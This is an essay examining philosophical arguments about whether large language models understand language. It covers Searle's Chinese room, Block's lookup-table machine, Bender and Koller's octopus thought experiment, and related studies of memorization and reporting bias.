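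### Understanding as a useful attribution

In this calculation, understanding is a hidden fact that good conversation may or may not reveal. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, think this view is wrong. People cannot observe one another's mental states either, and attribute them because doing so is useful.

Van Dijk and colleagues draw on what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If someone is running towards a bus stop, an onlooker who assumes that she wants to catch the bus can predict that she may wave to the driver, without knowing anything about her neurons. For van Dijk and colleagues, this usefulness is enough to justify talking about her desires. In the same way, people can justify talking about what a language model "knows" or "confuses" if it helps them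 phrase a request, explain an error or judge whether to rely on an answer. The stance is less useful for tasks such as landing a rover on Mars, where engineers do better with physics.

This view makes scaling directly relevant to whether models understand. Anyone with a copy of ELIZA's rules can predict its replies from them, so attributing beliefs to it adds little. Nobody can predict a large model's reply by working through billions of parameters in their head, but "it thinks I mean the other Paris" often predicts it well enough. As models become more coherent across more subjects, such explanations work more often, and the case for using them gets stronger. On this view, understanding requires no further ingredient that a bigger model might still lack.

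The main objection is that a useful attribution can be false. The persona in the Finnish experiment was a student or working adult aged 18 to 35 living in Finland. A judge who thought the witness believed this about itself could have predicted its messages quite well, yet hardly anyone would say the model sincerely believed it. A pragmatist can reasonably reply that "it is playing a part" is a better attribution, because it also predicts what will happen when someone changes the prompt. A pragmatist therefore need not accept whatever a trusting judge thinks after five minutes, and has a reason to prefer aggressive probing to friendly conversation.

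A harder version of the objection is that usefulness depends on who is doing the predicting. Suppose an engineer could calculate every output of a model directly from its parameters. She would not need to describe the model as understanding anything, but it would be odd to say that it stopped understanding when she finished her calculation. It would be odder still to say this of a person whose brain a neuroscientist had learned to predict. If attributing understanding to a system helps everyone else predict it, something about the system presumably explains why, and the critics want to know what that is.

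Van Dijk and colleagues would say that the critics are asking about states that are in principle inaccessible from outside. That seems hasty, because scientists regularly infer things they cannot observe, and researchers can inspect and alter the inside of a network much more freely than a living brain. Van Dijk and colleagues do not object to such research. They also accept that scientists may refuse to attribute mental states to models even when ordinary users find doing so helpful, because a scientific explanation has to fit with other accepted theories as well as predict behaviour.

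Rapaport similarly argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent. He also warns that models' answers are not trustworthy. Someone who accepts the AI summary at the top of a Google search has, in effect, treated it as a knowledgeable person's reply. If the summary is wrong, treating it that way has led to a bad prediction, and a pragmatist can count the error as a reason not to do so. But the summary fails by the reader's standard, and the pragmatic view does not require the model to have a standard of its own.

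## The Chinese room and the lookup table

Around 1980, two American philosophers described machines that talk perfectly but work in an obviously mindless way. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. Ned Block imagined a computer that finds every reply in a store of ready-made conversations. Both concluded that good conversation does not guarantee a mind. The better performance that comes with scaling cannot refute Searle's argument, but simple arithmetic shows that no real language model could be Block's machine.

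### The man in the room

Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Readers will say that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this, and Schank's programs could give the same answer. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980) tested this claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* by imagining that he did the program's work himself.

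Searle imagines that he is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by their shapes. He uses the rules to work out which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that he is handing back answers. The rules are so good that his answers look just like a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English ones.

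Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, later set out the reasoning in steps, which amount to this:

1. Computer programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about that election.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor guarantees it.
4. So running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor guarantees one.

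The Chinese room is meant to support premise 3. The man has everything a program could give him and still does not know what the symbols mean.

Searle denied that anything could think merely because it ran the right program, which is a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. A computer simulation of a stomach doesn't digest pizza, and he saw no reason to expect more from a simulation of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument's broader lesson is that minds must result from biological processes. But Searle wrote in 1990 that he had not tried to show that only biological systems can think. He regarded brains as machines and left open whether people could make a thinking machine out of silicon.

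Some simulations actually do what they simulate, which makes that comparison less decisive. A simulated calculator on a phone, for example, really adds. To know whether a simulation of understanding would understand, we would first need to know whether understanding is more like digesting or adding, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Why better performance is no answer

Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so even a model that never made another mistake wouldn't be a counterexample to his argument. GPT-4.5 came closer to the situation he described when it convinced most interrogators that it was human, and its success isn't a counterexample for the same reason.

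Searle accepted that behaviour could be evidence. If a robot behaved just like a person, he wrote, it would be "irresistible" to suppose that it had mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour, we would drop the idea. With language models, we know that a program produces the behaviour before the conversation starts, so on his view their fluency is not evidence that they understand.

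The room also suggests what Searle would say about error. If the man misreads a rule and hands back symbols meaning that the customer ate the burnt hamburger, Chinese readers will mark the answer wrong. But the man has no false belief about a hamburger. His only mistake was about the rule. If Searle is right, a program's output can fail other people's standards without the program misrepresenting anything, and a better program would only fail them less often.

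Other well-known sceptics did make predictions that scaling could test. In the 1970s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a computer would not acquire common sense by storing millions of facts, because the hard part is knowing which facts matter in a given situation. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, point out that GPT-3's text often seemed to show this kind of common sense. They conclude that practical progress has made some of the classic sceptical arguments obsolete. These arguments tended to assume that producing sensible language requires understanding. If that were true, the models' success would be a reason to say they understand.

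Durt and colleagues reject that assumption and still deny that models understand. They think people's use of words leaves patterns in text that carry part of the words' meaning. A network that models these patterns can therefore write text that makes sense to readers. This explanation also poses a problem for Searle, although he never predicted that machines would fail. If a model has only the form of language, it is surprising that it can rearrange that form into new, relevant text. Durt and colleagues take this ability as a sign that form and meaning are less separate than premise 3 suggests.

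### The whole system, and the robot

The most popular objection to Searle's Chinese room argument, the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answered with a version in which the man memorizes the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head, without the room. The man then contains the entire system but still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system can't understand it either, because it is only a part of him.

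A defender can say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike, because the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also objected that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding was its good answers, and whether good answers are enough was the question at issue. He added that if turning inputs into outputs were enough, we might have to say that a stomach understands.

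Searle's complaint about the missing evidence is fair, but having the man memorize the rules does not prove his point. One computer can emulate another, and the emulated machine may open a file that none of the host's own programs can read. Similarly, the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that there is no understanding in the process he carries out. If someone asks him in Chinese whether he understands Chinese, the rules will lead him to answer yes. If someone asks in English, he will say no. Searle trusts the English answer, which is reasonable if the question is about the man, but the systems reply is about the whole system. The reply shows a gap in Searle's argument but gives no positive reason to think that the system understands.

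The "robot reply" tries to supply such a reason by connecting the symbols to the world. In this version, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle remarked that this reply already concedes that thinking is not only a matter of handling symbols, since it adds causal contact with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and is still just matching shapes.

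Many leading models now take in images, so developers have partly built what the robot reply describes. Searle's answer applies to these models with little change, because an image reaches the network as a long list of numbers, and a man in a room could work on those numbers without knowing they came from a camera. But his answer has the same weakness as before, because it addresses what the man would know, while the robot reply is about what the robot would know.

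### Replies that depend on size and speed

Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. But they objected that he was not entitled to assume premise 3, which they thought provided about 90 per cent of the support for his conclusion. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), they explained why by inventing a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist who had suggested in 1864 that light and electromagnetic waves were the same thing.

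The critic reasons that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone neither amount to luminance nor guarantee it. He concludes that electricity and magnetism neither amount to light nor guarantee it. To support this, he describes a man in a dark room waving a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the man is producing electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black.

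Maxwell was right. The man does produce waves, but he would have to move the magnet about 10^15 times faster to make them visible. The critic might well have insisted that speed was irrelevant, since the room already contained everything Maxwell said light was made of. Churchland and Churchland conclude that failing to see understanding in a room tells us little about what understanding consists of. Only further research could settle that, as it did for light.

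Searle replied that the Churchlands' analogy fails because electromagnetism gives a causal explanation of light, whereas symbols have no causal powers apart from bringing about the next step of the program. The hardware has causal powers, but his opponents say the hardware doesn't matter. He was right that nobody can explain how symbol manipulation would produce understanding the way physicists can explain light. But the Churchlands needed only to show that a dark room could not have refuted Maxwell. A defender of programs can also say that a running program is a physical process, and that what matters is the pattern in which its steps cause one another, not the material it runs on.

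Dennett, whose intentional stance van Dijk and colleagues adopted, made a related complaint in a 1991 book. He thought Searle's story worked only because readers imagined "too simple a case" and drew the obvious conclusion from it. A program that could hold such a conversation might carry out billions of actions. In Dennett's view, anyone who admits they have no idea whether such a complex system would understand has conceded that the story proves nothing.

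Current models strengthen this complaint. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters to compute each token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A man who did one of these operations every second, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years to produce one token and 19 million years for an answer of 300 tokens. Imagining someone shuffling slips of paper for an afternoon is a poor guide to whether anything in this much longer process understands Chinese.

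Searle had also considered machines built like brains. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who know no Chinese, each doing the job of one unit in a neural network. Churchland and Churchland replied that no single neuron understands English either. They calculated that a reasonable imitation of a brain, with its 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^3 connections, would take at least 10^14 people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They thought that if someone did assemble such a system, we should assume by default that it could think.

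The Churchlands believed that neural networks escaped the original argument anyway, because networks transform patterns of activity rather than follow rules for symbols. Searle had the stronger argument, because a single worker can carry out a network's parallel steps one at a time, and developers run language models as ordinary arithmetic on chips. So the change from hand-written rules to trained networks doesn't refute premise 1.

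These replies make scale relevant only as a reason to distrust Searle's intuition. The larger and faster the process, the less we learn by imagining a man doing it slowly. That leaves premise 3 with little support, but it does not show that the premise is false. Dennett stressed that he was not offering his imagined conversation as proof that a computer could understand.

### Do language models have more than form?

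Some people think language models show that Searle was wrong. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright argues that it was reasonable in 1980 to say that programs had "only a syntax but no semantics", but that it no longer is. During training, a language model assigns each word a long list of numbers, which acts as the word's position on a map with thousands of dimensions. Words with similar meanings end up close together.

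Wright gives a simplified map that places animals by how deadly and how fast they are. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 from the scorpion (the square root of 3² + 1²) and about 7.3 from the tiger, so on this map it is more like the scorpion. Searle's rule book, as Wright reads it, has only rules for turning one string of shapes into another, and nothing like this map.

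Wright correctly says that a model's numbers are organized by meaning in a way that Schank's symbols were not. But the man in the room could calculate that (8, 3) is nearer to (5, 2) than to (10, 10) without knowing that the numbers described animals. The labels "deadly" and "fast" are part of Wright's description of the map, and a real model's map has none. Searle could accept everything Wright says about the map and still ask what makes it a map of animals.

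Searle argued that nothing in the symbols makes one interpretation of them more correct than another. Suppose the man in the room gets bored and decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone looking in through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Searle thought there was no limit to such interpretations.

Scale does seem to weaken his claim that anything goes, since a richer map leaves fewer interpretations that fit. Wright's three pairs of numbers could just as well represent restaurants rated for price and noise. Tens of thousands of words in thousands of dimensions are much harder to reinterpret, because the new interpretation has to preserve all the distances at once and also make sense of every conversation the model has. A critic can still say that only the people who interpret the map can notice that it fits, even if the fit is perfect.

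Wright expects the objection that positions on a map relate words only to other words. He replies that a model that accepts images can also connect the word "apple" to a picture of an apple, and would "know an apple if it met one on the street". This is the robot reply again, and Searle's answer still depends on whether we can infer anything about the system from the man's ignorance.

Wright also tries to keep consciousness out of the argument. He defines understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. He says Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness. It does, in passing, but Searle's argument does not depend on it. Anyone who thinks understanding has to feel like something will not accept Wright's definition, and he grants that for them the question about machines may stay open forever.

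Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, responds directly to that person. He argues that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. Where they do, he says, they depend on what Block calls access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of a system is available to many others. He thinks current models can reproduce this. He does not claim that models have phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience.

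If Masley is right that the feeling of understanding is mostly irrelevant, the Chinese room loses some of its appeal, because one thing readers notice when they imagine being the man is that they don't feel they understand Chinese. The man still has a separate problem, which is that he can't say what the symbols refer to.

Masley worries that people who deny that models can "really think" then infer that models will never discover anything new or extend a line of reasoning to an unfamiliar case. Scaling can refute those predictions, but Searle did not make them.

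### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block attacked the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He too granted his machine perfect conversation, but he blamed its lack of intelligence on the particular way it produced its replies, not on programs in general.

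Block's machine relies on the number of possible one-hour conversations being finite, since English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour. A large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by always asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

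The machine would pass any one-hour Turing test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Its mistakes would presumably be the programmers' too, such as naming the wrong capital of Australia in Aunt Bertha's script.

Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. He seems brilliant until somebody finds out how he does it. Block thought that people ordinarily judge intelligence by performance, but accept that learning how someone produced a performance can change their judgment.

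Block's view allows for minds unlike ours. He imagined Martians who behave as we do but process information quite differently, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He also believed that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. Searle argued that no program could be enough for a mind, whereas Block leaves open the possibility that a language model is intelligent, depending on what goes on inside it.

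In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) disputes that we need to look inside the machine. He holds that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had already considered one possible behavioural sign, that a machine with last year's recordings could not discuss this week's news. He answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't either, and that the programmers could always update the recordings.

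### Why no language model is a full lookup table

If a conversation has 200 steps, with only ten sensible things to say at each step, there are 10^200 possible conversations. Block's own figures were larger. He started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposed that 10^15 of them made sense, and allowed a hundred sentences per hour, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500.

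The programmers could save space with a branching tree, which Block also described. The machine needs only one reply to each thing the other person might say, so the tree branches only on that person's 100 turns, but it still needs about 10^100 replies.

A language model with 10^12 parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

| Quantity | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| One-hour conversations, on Block's figures | 10^1500 |
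| Conversations with ten choices at each of 200 steps | 10^200 |
| Replies needed in the tree version | 10^100 |
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10^80 |
| Bits in a model with 10^12 parameters | 1.6 × 10^13 |

Even if each reply took up a single bit, the model would run out of storage after the other person's thirteenth turn. A model that keeps making sense for a hundred turns, whatever the person says, therefore cannot be looking up its replies in a complete list. It has to generalize, which means working out replies to conversations it has not stored. A model that stored the list in compressed form would also be generalizing, because a list can shrink this much only if a few shared regularities generate its entries, and the model would have to use those regularities to produce a reply.

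Block knew that his machine was too big to build, but he replied that it only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. The storage calculation therefore does not undermine his argument, but it does rule out the possibility that real models are full lookup tables.

The size of a lookup table rules it out only for long conversations. The games in Jones and Bergen's Turing test typically ran to eight messages. If the interrogator sends four of them and has ten choices each time, the tree needs just 11,110 replies, which would fit easily on a phone. Ten choices is far too few to cover what people might type. With a thousand choices, the tree needs about 10^12 replies, and at a hundred bits each these would take up six times the space in the model. Still, a table could come much closer to handling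 a short chat on familiar topics than an hour of determined questioning.

### How much models memorize

A model that generalizes may also have memorized a lot. Block foresaw such a hybrid, which would combine a relatively small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's for inputs they didn't cover. He thought it might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and wander off the subject.

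Researchers can measure some memorization directly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginnings of passages from their training text and checked whether the models continued them word for word. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had memorized at least 1 per cent of its training text in this sense. Models reproduced more when they were larger, when the passage had appeared many times in training and when the prompt was longer. The 1 per cent is a minimum because the test can miss passages that a different prompt would have brought out.

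Scaling therefore increases memorization as well as the ability to handle new cases. If a larger model answers a well-known exam question correctly, it may have reasoned better or memorized the answer, and the score alone doesn't show which.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates how much a model can store in total. The researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorizing them. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorized until they were full. With more text, they memorized less about particular passages and generalized more.

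The largest of these models had 1.5 billion parameters. If the same rate holds for a model with 10^12 parameters, it could memorize about 3.6 × 10^12 bits, less than a quarter of the raw storage in the table above. Suppose, as an invented example, that its training text has 10^13 tokens, each containing two bits of information that a good predictor of English could not have guessed. That makes 2 × 10^13 bits, so the model could store at most 18 per cent of the text, even if it used all its capacity to do so.

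### What generalizing does not settle

Even a simple program can generalize. ELIZA's rules fit into about two hundred lines of code, and they produce some reply to sentences its programmer never thought of. A remark about someone's father, for example, may get the answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" ELIZA understands nothing about fathers, even though it isn't a table of conversations. A modern model's replies fit what people say far better, so it must be using much richer regularities. We can't tell from the storage calculation whether these are a correct model of what the conversation is about or a very large collection of shallower patterns.

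Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the ability to respond sensibly without the required resources growing explosively. A language model comes closer to meeting this condition than Block's machine. Block replied that accepting this suggestion means conceding his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its answers.

Block also doubted that the condition was enough. He imagined a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in someone's body and so predicts what that person would type. It stores no conversations, and it could run for a decade as easily as for an hour. Block thought it would be calculating the paths of particles and not thinking about philosophy, even when it typed good philosophy. He admitted he had only sketched an argument for this. His verdict is much less convincing here than for the lookup table, since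 the simulation contains a counterpart of everything that happens in the person's brain.

Block could not say exactly what the lookup table lacked. He called it "richness" of information processing and suggested that it might have something to do with applying abstract principles to solve problems and to learn. He had no fluent machine to examine in 1981, but researchers now have many, and they can look for such richness inside a trained network, as they did with one that had learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves.

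## The octopus that learns only from messages

Searle's room gives perfect answers by assumption. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) considered machines that learn from text, and expected their answers to reveal a lack of understanding sooner or later. They argued that no amount of text could teach a system what language means, and illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Their appendix also gave a sum they thought no pure language model could do, but by the time they presented the paper, a language model could do similar sums.

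### Two islanders and a cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

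Bender and Koller thought the octopus might manage small talk, which only has to be internally coherent. But suppose A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it cannot build a catapult and try it. It may reply "Cool idea, great job!" because it has noticed that B often said this when A wrote about similar-sounding things. If A is satisfied, it is because she has read a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, and that A would notice if she survived long enough.

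The argument behind the story depends on their definitions. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to get across or bring about, and it concerns something outside language, although that can be as abstract as a bank account. Meaning is a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

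E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M is the set of pairs (e, i) where people can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding an utterance means working out i from e. Listeners do this with the help of the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever anyone uses it. In one of Bender and Koller's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". From the conventional meaning, the listener knows only that "Napoleon" refers to a French emperor, so she has to infer that the photographer wants her to tuck a hand inside her coat.

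Every pair in M consists of an expression and an intent, but a text contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that a learner given only text cannot find out which intents the expressions are paired with. A longer text doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions.

Bender and Koller make the same argument about Java, a programming language. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on the website GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. If someone asks it to run a program, it has no way to produce the right output. They agree that this test is unfair, but say this supports their argument because the unfairness comes from what the training data lacks.

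### The sum in the appendix

The claim that text cannot teach meaning rests on a definition and a premise about one-sided data, so no test score directly contradicts it. But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and in the appendix they tried two tests on GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. GPT-2 did no better with the bear. One continuation recommended punching it with a stick and running to the store. Another, in the voice of Crocodile Dundee, suggested hugging the bear and dying.

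OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, two months before Bender and Koller's paper appeared at a conference. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 226 times as many as the GPT-2 in that paper's appendix, and it too was trained only to predict text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the prompt included some worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80 per cent of three-digit additions. Size made a large difference, as a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit problems right. Without worked examples, the full model's accuracy fell to 77 per cent for two digits and 34 per cent for three, according to *A survey on GPT-3* (2022).

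GPT-3 could have memorized "three plus five equals eight". It is much less likely to have memorized most three-digit additions, since there are about 800,000 of them. Its accuracy fell to 9 per cent on five-digit sums, so it had not mastered addition in general. But it could do single-digit sums, and the prediction was that a system of its kind could not.

Models in 2026 have gone from adding numbers to producing computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures. These proofs are a less direct answer to Bender and Koller than GPT-3's ability to add numbers, because developers now also train models with rewards for correct solutions, and a model trained this way is no longer a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense.

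It is harder to judge whether language models can handle the bear example. In 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice from GPT-3, but only after some coaxing. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test does not settle the question either, because most of those games involved small talk, which Bender and Koller had expected the octopus to manage.

### Whether the examples were tests

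Julian Michael, who later led the survey of language researchers, examined the dispute in an essay, *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He thinks that people who run the prompts through newer models miss the point, because the examples were "illustrative, not diagnostic". The bear example was meant to make readers notice the abilities B would use to answer: dealing with something new, imagining what will happen next and guessing what A needs. A model that partly reproduces park rangers' advice on bears may have none of these abilities. Michael quotes Bender's remark in the conference chat that the point wasn't really whether the octopus could fool A.

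This is a fair reading of the octopus story but not of the appendix. The appendix's claim about "any pure LM" is a prediction, and it was false. Bender and Koller also used the failures as evidence, explaining GPT-2's useless advice by saying that it did not know what the words meant. Anyone who counts bad answers against a model must also give it some credit for good ones. Michael similarly thinks sceptics may reasonably be unmoved by good scores, provided they are equally unmoved by the appendix.

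He also points out that the appendix tested GPT-2 on something it had never learned to do. GPT-2 was trained to continue web text plausibly, and people on the web write false sums, jokes and stories. Even a perfect imitation of a novelist would sometimes get sums wrong. One of the five continuations became a scene with Elsa and Olaf from *Frozen*, in which somebody answers "seven" and the conversation moves on.

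Koller agreed in the chat that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a system that had learned only from form. No finite number of successes can refute this claim, because the system might always fail the next test. For the same reason, we can infer very little from it about what any particular model will be able to do.

Defenders of the principle can also concede that some tasks people thought required meaning do not. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate text in each, without any translated examples. They write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. That may be true, but if arithmetic, translation and advice about bears all turn out not to need meaning,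 then a system's ignorance of meaning no longer explains any of its failures.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail because people constantly have new things to say, so it "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to keep up without grasping what people intend. But real models generalize, as the storage calculation for Block's machine showed. How far generalizing over text can take them is still an open question.

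### What people don't bother to write

A more measurable shortcoming of text is that people rarely write down what everyone knows. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because readers assume bananas are yellow. Researchers call this reporting bias. It provides a test of a practical version of the octopus argument, since a system that only learns patterns in text should get the colours of ordinary things wrong.

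In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked crowd workers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. For 198 of the objects, such as carrots and spinach, people mostly agreed on one typical colour. The researchers had language models complete sentences like "Most bananas are ..." and checked which colour was the most probable. For the one-colour objects, picking the colour word that most often came before the object's name in books gave the right answer 43.9 per cent of the time. The best version of GPT-2 scored 40.4 per cent, and the best text-only model scored 42.9. These models seemed to have learned how people write about the objects rather than what the objects look like.

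Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). The table gives the percentage of one-colour objects for which each model preferred the right colour, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five. The GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates, because OpenAI did not publish them for these versions.

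| Model | Parameters (billions) | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.35 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 | 30.8 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 | 39.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 | 53.0 | 80.8 |

Across all 521 objects, with five examples, the correlation between PaLM's answers and people's judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew. Its correlation with the book counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60, so the larger models did not improve by fitting the word counts more closely. Liu and colleagues looked through ten of the largest model's errors on one-colour objects and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket.

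They mention several reasons for caution. The counts covered only colour words right next to the object's name, and a larger model may have picked up on statements spread over longer passages. It may also have learned that "most" signals a typical case. Either way, the model would still have learned from text that bananas are yellow, so neither possibility supports the view that text cannot teach this. A more serious limit is that a model can match objects to 11 colour words without knowing how the colours relate to each other, for instance that scarlet is a kind of red.

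Text under-reports the obvious, but a large enough model can correct for much of this, so scaling has answered one empirical worry quite well. But Bender and Koller could accept all the results in the table and reply that the octopus has only learned to put the word "yellow" after the word "bananas".

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think this reply assumes the wrong theory of meaning. They argue that a concept gets most of its meaning from its role among other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. For example, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining each separately. Most people who use it could say little about what a force ultimately is, but their thoughts about force still have meaning.

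A more everyday example is the postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so familiarity with actual stamps cannot determine the concept. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, a system that has learned how "stamp", "pay", "letter" and "deliver" are related has learned a good part of what "stamp" means.

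Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach such roles because people's concepts produced the text. Physicists can build a theory of gravity from records of the moon's movements, even though the records contain no gravity, because gravity caused the movements. Bender and Koller's argument is weakest where it moves from "the intents aren't in the data" to "nobody can learn them from the data". Scientists and statisticians often recover hidden causes from their effects, though whether the effects contain enough information has to be determined case by case.

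Some of Piantadosi and Hill's other examples don't count against Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. These are meaningful words that refer to nothing physical, such as "justice", or to nothing at all, such as "perpetual motion machine". Bender and Koller defined meaning by intents, which they allowed to be about abstract or purely hypothetical worlds.

On intents, Piantadosi and Hill answer the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender and several co-authors introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They reply that a parrot lacks the rich internal states that cause a language model's output. If those states have conceptual roles, the model's sentences express something. Piantadosi and Hill also think models probably do some implicit planning when they write. That was a guess in 2022, and checking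 it requires looking inside a model.

The two sides partly agree about what the octopus could learn, but disagree about whether it amounts to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects. Bender and Koller accept that it might learn which words are similar and which can replace each other, and say that models learn "some reflection of meaning". Piantadosi and Hill call what the octopus has learned a partial grasp of meaning, like that of people who knew water before anyone knew it was H2O. Bender and Koller consider it useful, but not yet meaning.

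### How small a foothold would do

It matters, then, how much the octopus would still have to learn if it came ashore. Michael imagines that it has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of these scales are. It follows the cable to the beach and asks A to show it examples, such as something light and something dark. After a few demonstrations it can point to something lavender, although nobody has shown it that colour. Michael finds it hard to accept any account of where it learned the word except "partly underwater, and partly on land".

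A rough calculation suggests that the octopus learned most of what it needed to know about colour words from the messages alone. Suppose it has the arrangement of colour words exactly right, and its eyes turn out to sort colours along the same three scales. There are six ways to pair the scales in its head with the scales it sees, and each of the three could run in either direction, which makes 6 × 2³ = 48 possibilities. Six well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to settle which is right, and the octopus can then match every colour word in the language to its colour.

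The octopus might not need even those. If three words are 2, 3 and 4 apart in its arrangement, and three colours are 2, 3 and 4 apart to its eyes, only one pairing of words with colours fits, and the octopus can find it without help. If the distances were all equal, all six pairings would fit equally well. In the argument about Searle's symbols, a critic could say that only an outside interpreter would notice that a map fits the world, but here the octopus finds the fit itself.

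This is relevant to another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model trained on English text and many photographs, without any information about which words go with which pictures. They thought such a model could not determine how many dogs in a photograph were jumping. But if the text and the pictures are similar enough in structure, the model could in principle match the words to the pictures.

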